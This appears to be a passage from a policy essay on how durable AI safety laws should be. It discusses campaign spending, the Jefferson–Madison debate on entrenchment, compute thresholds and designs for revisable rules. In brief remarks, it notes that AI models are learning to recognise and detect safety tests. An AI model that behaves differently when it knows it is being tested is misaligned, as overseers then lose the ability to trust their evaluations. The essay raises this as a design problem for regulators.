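A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, suggests otherwise. In *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), opposition to a local facility fell from 57% to 38% when the question attached safety rules. Some respondents may care about both data centers and AI safety, but people often react better to any offer that comes with safeguards.

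Campaigners for frontier AI rules would be unwise to rely on opponents of data centres. Many of those opponents would be satisfied if developers paid for their own power plants or built elsewhere, and neither change would require developers to test more models.

Local limits on data centres show how quickly a rule can create beneficiaries. National Law Review notes that existing data centres face less new competition and may be able to charge higher rents. Some owners could defend limits that their industry opposed. Local campaigners have also made some limits hard to repeal. In Monterey Park, California, only another public vote can lift the ban that voters approved in June, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

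### What the campaign money bought

Two political networks with money from the AI industry fought over regulation in 2026. Public First, which wants stricter rules, is backed by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Leading the Future's donors include Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the midterms | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
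| Candidates for Congress backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%) |

NDTV Profit reported these figures when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

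The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent 8 million dollars against him and Public First spent 15 million for him, and he lost. The campaign against him may have discouraged other legislators from pursuing AI safety laws, but it also mobilised safety campaigners and led to the staff protest at OpenAI.

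Money did not reliably buy loyalty either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help. State laws can evidently give politicians a record they want to defend in Washington.

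Laws are hard both to pass and to repeal, so campaign money is probably more effective at blocking changes than at winning them. That favours the AI industry while Congress has no law on frontier AI, but it would favour defenders of such a law once it passed.

### Defenders of rules that have stopped working

Groups that profit from a rule may keep defending it after it stops being useful. Texas long required yearly safety inspections for private cars, and garages earned a fee for each one. The economists Alex Hoagland and Trevor Woolley studied New Jersey, which ended similar inspections in 2010, and found no significant rise in accidents caused by car failure. The inspection industry still fought repeal in Texas, which didn't end the requirement for most private vehicles until 2025.

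AI auditors could do the same with a test that models have learned to recognise. The danger is greatest when a law names one test or lets a few firms certify each other's methods. A law that specifies what an audit must establish, and accepts any method that does so, gives rival auditors a reason to expose an outdated test. Keeping the people who choose the tests separate from the firms that sell them would also help.

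How the defenders earn their money also matters. An auditor paid per test earns the same whether or not the test finds anything, but an insurer that covers accidents loses money when a test misses a danger, so it has reason to demand a better one. Congress could create more defenders of this kind by requiring large developers to insure against the damage their models cause. Premiums would be hard to set with so few past accidents, and no private insurer could cover the worst catastrophes. But insurers would have money at stake in whether the rules prevented smaller incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's network.

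## Keeping durable rules open to correction

A barrier to repeal also blocks corrections, so entrenching an AI rule makes sense only if the people writing it are likely to judge better than the people who inherit it. Philosophers and lawyers have debated since the eighteenth century whether a democracy may act on that assumption.

### The democratic objection

Thomas Jefferson thought that no generation had the right to make a permanent law. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces without using it up. From a French table of death rates, he calculated that half the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He reasoned that most of the people who had made a law would be gone by then,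 so the law should expire too.

Jefferson argued that the next generation's power to repeal a law it dislikes is not enough, because factions, bribery, unequal representation and procedural obstacles often prevent repeal even when most people want it. He concluded that a law with a time limit is "much more manageable than one which needs a repeal".

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison answered in February 1790 that the same obstacles would prevent renewal. He feared that laws everyone relied on would lapse, that people would fight over their replacements, and that property would lose value as each expiry date approached. He argued that leaving a law alone can count as consenting to it. He also thought that the living sometimes owe something to the dead, for example when an earlier generation borrowed money to repel an invasion.

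Jefferson and Madison agreed that changing the law is difficult, and this difficulty favours whatever happens when nobody acts. A minority could end a good AI safety law under Jefferson's scheme by blocking its renewal, or keep a bad one in force under Madison's by blocking its repeal.

The English jurist William Blackstone gave a legal version of the objection in the 1760s. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) quotes his rule that "acts of parliament derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not". Blackstone reasoned that every parliament has the same absolute authority, and that a parliament able to bind later ones would be superior to them.

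For example, a British act of 2011 required two-thirds of MPs to agree to an early election. When the government fell short of that in 2019, the Commons passed a short bill the next day that set an election date and needed only a simple majority. A British AI act that required a two-thirds vote for its own repeal would probably be just as easy to get around.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron bases his objection on disagreement. In *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, Estlund reports Waldron's view that reasonable people disagree about all important political matters. A political decision can therefore be justified only by a fair majority procedure in a large and diverse body that debates it. A majority that locks in its own answer claims more authority for that answer than the vote gave it. Waldron's premise holds for AI, since experts who have read the same evidence differ widely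 about the chance of a catastrophe.

### Precommitment and its critics

Defenders of entrenchment often compare it to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster, the social theorist who popularised the comparison, describes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) the common view that a people uses constitutions to guard against its own "predictable tendency to make unwise decisions". He had come to doubt this view, because the people who write constitutions are often trying to bind their opponents.

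In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) argues that the comparison with Ulysses fails when people disagree. Ulysses knew in advance that the song would impair his judgement. Waldron contrasts him with a woman who settles on one religious belief after long doubt, locks up her theology books and tells a friend never to return the key. If her doubts come back and she asks for the key, a friend who refuses is taking sides in a real disagreement. A court or agency that enforces a constraint also differs from the ropes that held Ulysses, because it has to decide for itself what the constraint means.

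Later governments will know more than today's about what AI can do, which is a reason not to bind them. But they may also be more tempted to skip a safety test, perhaps because a rival country is ahead or an election is near, and legislators can foresee that temptation. A legislature therefore has good reason to make the duty to test hard to waive, but much less reason to make the testing methods hard to change.

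In his 1988 essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, the political theorist Stephen Holmes defends some constraints as part of democracy itself. Rules about elections and debate restrict a majority, but no majority could form or act without them, much as people couldn't speak to each other without grammar. This argument supports a duty on companies to report dangerous capabilities, because later voters and legislators need that information to make decisions, but it gives little support to some other safety rules, such as a particular numerical threshold.

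Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule go further and argue that an ordinary legislature should be free to bind its successors. In their main example, a Congress wants to keep bicycles out of a park. It could ban them and require a two-thirds majority to lift the ban, or it could replace the smooth paths with gravel. Either choice obstructs a later majority that wants to allow cycling, yet nobody thinks gravel paths are unconstitutional. They also point out that everyone accepts sunset clauses, which bind later legislatures by ending a law on a set date unless they act to renew it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) likewise find only an "uneasy case" for restricting formal entrenchment while permitting policies that are hard to reverse in practice.

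Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, objects that Posner and Vermeule's case is incoherent because they never say whether courts should enforce an entrenched law. The US Senate's experience supports him. Its rules require a two-thirds vote to end debate on changing those rules, but in 2013 a simple majority exempted most nominations from the filibuster, and no court intervened. Sterk also warns that interest groups could use entrenchment to impose burdens on later generations.

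As a compromise, *Symmetric Entrenchment* (Rappaport and McGinnis, 2003) presumes that an entrenched law is desirable only if passing it required the same supermajority as repealing it. The higher hurdle should improve the law's quality, and it stops a narrow majority from locking in its preferences. By this standard, 51 senators should not be able to pass an AI law that takes 67 to repeal. Most US statutes already come close to meeting the standard, because passing and repealing a law both normally take 60 senators.

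Posner and Vermeule accept that entrenchment prevents a later majority from using what it has learned. They think legislators should weigh that drawback against the value of commitment in each case. The drawback seems unusually serious for AI.

### Compute thresholds

Biden's 2023 order, the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all use a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations. This was a sensible measure in 2023, because more training usually produced a more capable model and a company could estimate the number of operations before training began.

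Training computation has become a less useful measure because models now also gain ability from computation at the time of use. In 2024 OpenAI reported that its o1 model scored higher the longer it worked on a problem. California's SB 53 counts the computation used for training and later modifications, but not the computation a customer uses to run the finished model.

In a hypothetical example, one developer trains a model with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and it completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks. Another developer trains a model with only $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and it completes 30% of the tasks at first, but 60% when given a hundred times as much computation per task. The law covers only the first model, although anyone who can pay for the extra computation can get the same ability from the second.

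More efficient training causes a similar error. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that would have taken $10^{26}$ operations to train in 2023 takes $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026, and the fixed threshold misses it. The threshold may also impose duties on large models that no longer pose unusual risks.

The June 2026 order switched to capability tests, a useful change that an entrenched threshold would have prevented. But a law that locked in a particular capability test would have a similar problem, because models are getting better at detecting tests. Laws can also entrench a decision not to regulate, as the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done.

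### When entrenchment is worth the risk

*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert 2019) describes a trade-off between stability, which lets people rely on the law, and responsiveness to majorities. A simple calculation with invented figures shows what the choice between them depends on.

| | Ordinary rule | Entrenched rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing the rule if it is good | 50% | 10% |
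| Chance of repairing the rule if it is bad | 60% | 20% |

Losing a good rule costs society 100, and being stuck with a bad one costs 50. If $p$ is the chance that the rule is good, the expected losses are

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} = p \times 0.5 \times 100 + (1-p) \times 0.4 \times 50 = 50p + 20(1-p),$$

$$L_{\text{entrenched}} = p \times 0.1 \times 100 + (1-p) \times 0.8 \times 50 = 10p + 40(1-p).$$

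Entrenchment cuts the expected loss from 41 to 19 when $p$ is 0.7, but raises it from 29 to 31 when $p$ is 0.3. The expected loss is the same with or without entrenchment when $p$ is one third.

Entrenchment can therefore be worthwhile even for a rule that is more likely to be bad than good, if losing a good rule does much more harm than keeping a bad one. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, entrenchment would be worthwhile only for a rule that is more likely to be good than bad.

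The chance that a technical rule is good also falls over time. Suppose it starts at 0.7, and each year there is a 15% chance that new technology makes a good rule bad. After four years $p$ is about 0.37, and after five it is about 0.31, which is below the break-even point. A legislature with these estimates should protect the rule for roughly four years and then let an ordinary majority change it.

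### When a successor has bad aims

The calculation assumes that a good rule stays good whichever government applies it. But a durable agency keeps its powers, staff and procedures when a government with bad aims takes over, and it may help that government do things it couldn't otherwise do.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) presents a formal model of a version of this problem. The model covers governments that use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who qualifies for a benefit, and not the regulation of frontier developers. To make the AI's decisions defensible, officials add standard criteria, records and checks. These make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also create a stable boundary between what passes review and what raises an alarm. A later government can learn where the boundary lies by submitting one version of a decision after another,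 and then abuse its power in ways that always pass.

In the model, a would-be autocrat who takes office can defeat the limits on his power by open abuse or by abuse that follows the procedures. The chance that at least one of these succeeds is

$$F = 1 - (1 - F_0)\,e^{-(\mu_0 + \eta x s)}.$$

Here $F_0$ is the chance that open abuse succeeds, $x$ is how much government work runs through the AI system, and $s$ is how standardised its checks are. The term $\mu_0$ is the risk of procedural abuse without such a system, and $\eta$ measures how weak the safeguards are against repeated attempts.

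Suppose $\mu_0$ is zero, $\eta x$ is 0.4, and open abuse succeeds half the time without standardisation, so $F$ is 50%. If raising $s$ to 0.5 cuts $F_0$ to 20%, $F$ falls to about 35%. If raising $s$ to 1 cuts $F_0$ only a little further, to 15%, $F$ rises back to 43%, leaving the government more vulnerable than it was with $s$ at 0.5.

Peterson also finds that later democratic governments may repair only part of the damage, because reworking a large installed system is expensive. Peterson derives these results mathematically and doesn't test them against data. They depend on the assumption that each further round of standardisation deters less open abuse than the last. The danger can disappear if clearer rules remove enough legal grey areas.

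A similar problem could arise at an AI safety regulator, although the model doesn't cover one. Suppose a regulator has licensed frontier models for ten years using a fixed checklist. A government that wanted to punish a company could study past decisions, find which objections the courts had upheld, and use them to delay the company's next licence. In the calculation above, entrenching a rule with $p$ at 0.7 reduced the expected loss by 22. If the durable regulator would let a hostile successor do harm worth 200, that harm would outweigh the benefit once the chance of such a successor exceeded 11%.

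Peterson's remedies keep the records but make it harder for insiders to learn how the system works. They include three that a safety regulator could use: limiting how many versions of a decision political leaders can put through review, separating the reviewers from the officials who carry out decisions, and letting courts reverse abuses quickly.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
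|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends | A good rule can lapse by accident |
| Mandatory review | The rule stays the same | Legislators can ignore the review |
| Delegated updating | The current threshold stays, but an agency can change it | A hostile agency can change it until it covers nobody |
| Supermajority for repeal | The rule stays the same | A minority can block repairs |
| Fixed goal, adjustable methods | The goal stays, and officials can update the methods | Officials can choose feeble methods |

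**Sunset clauses.** Madison feared that laws would expire by accident, and this happened to a US programme that inspected security at high-risk chemical plants. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it in July 2023, but one senator objected to a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Congress had still not restored it two years later. A sunset clause is safer when it applies to a detail, such as a particular test, and leaves the underlying duty in force.

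**Mandatory reviews.** SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The review gives legislators evidence and a regular occasion to act, which helps more when they have neglected a rule than when they are deadlocked over it.

**Delegated updating.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can change that threshold unless the Parliament or the member states object, and it can also designate a dangerous model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Delegation suits compute thresholds well. As with chip export limits, a law could let an agency lower the threshold alone but require a legislative vote to raise it. Coverage would tend to grow under this rule, so each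 extension should expire after perhaps two years unless the agency justifies it again.

*Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* notes that some constitutions require a larger majority to amend them, while others require a referendum or the election of a new parliament. Sweden's parliament has to approve most constitutional changes twice, with an election in between. The election gives voters a chance to stop a temporary majority without giving a minority a permanent veto. This procedure would be much too slow for updating a technical threshold, but it could protect a basic duty to test dangerous models.

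**Fixed goals with adjustable methods.** A statute could prohibit the release of any model that gives untrained people substantial help with a biological weapon, and let expert testers revise every year how developers must show compliance. Suppose that under this design a good rule has a 20% chance of being lost and a bad one has a 55% chance of being repaired. With the same losses as before, the expected loss is about 21 when $p$ is 0.7 and 22 when $p$ is 0.3. That is almost as good as entrenchment in the first case and much better than either alternative in the second. The design therefore suits legislators who don't know how good their rule is.

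### Harms that cannot be undone

Jefferson's principle limits what the living may do as well as what laws they may pass. People with only a usufruct can't use up what belongs to their successors, and he denied that anyone could "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come". Later generations can at least overthrow a permanent law that restricts them, but they can't reverse the release of a dangerous model's weights.

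Sunset clauses are a poor choice for prohibitions on irreversible acts, unless the old rule continues until the legislature votes on a replacement. Companies can file missing reports after a reporting duty lapses for a month, but a single release of dangerous weights during a month-long lapse in a ban may be permanent. A fixed goal with adjustable methods suits these prohibitions better, especially if tightening the rule is easier than loosening it.

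Strict rules can also do permanent harm, because patients may die while a useful medical model awaits approval. A later government can prevent further deaths by approving the model, but it can't recall published weights. This difference justifies a higher barrier to releasing weights than to delaying their release.

Government orders to individual companies should instead expire by default, because a later government could misuse the power to issue them. For example, a government could order a short halt that only a court can extend, while the general duty not to release dangerous models stays in force. A mistaken order would then end without anyone having to admit the mistake.
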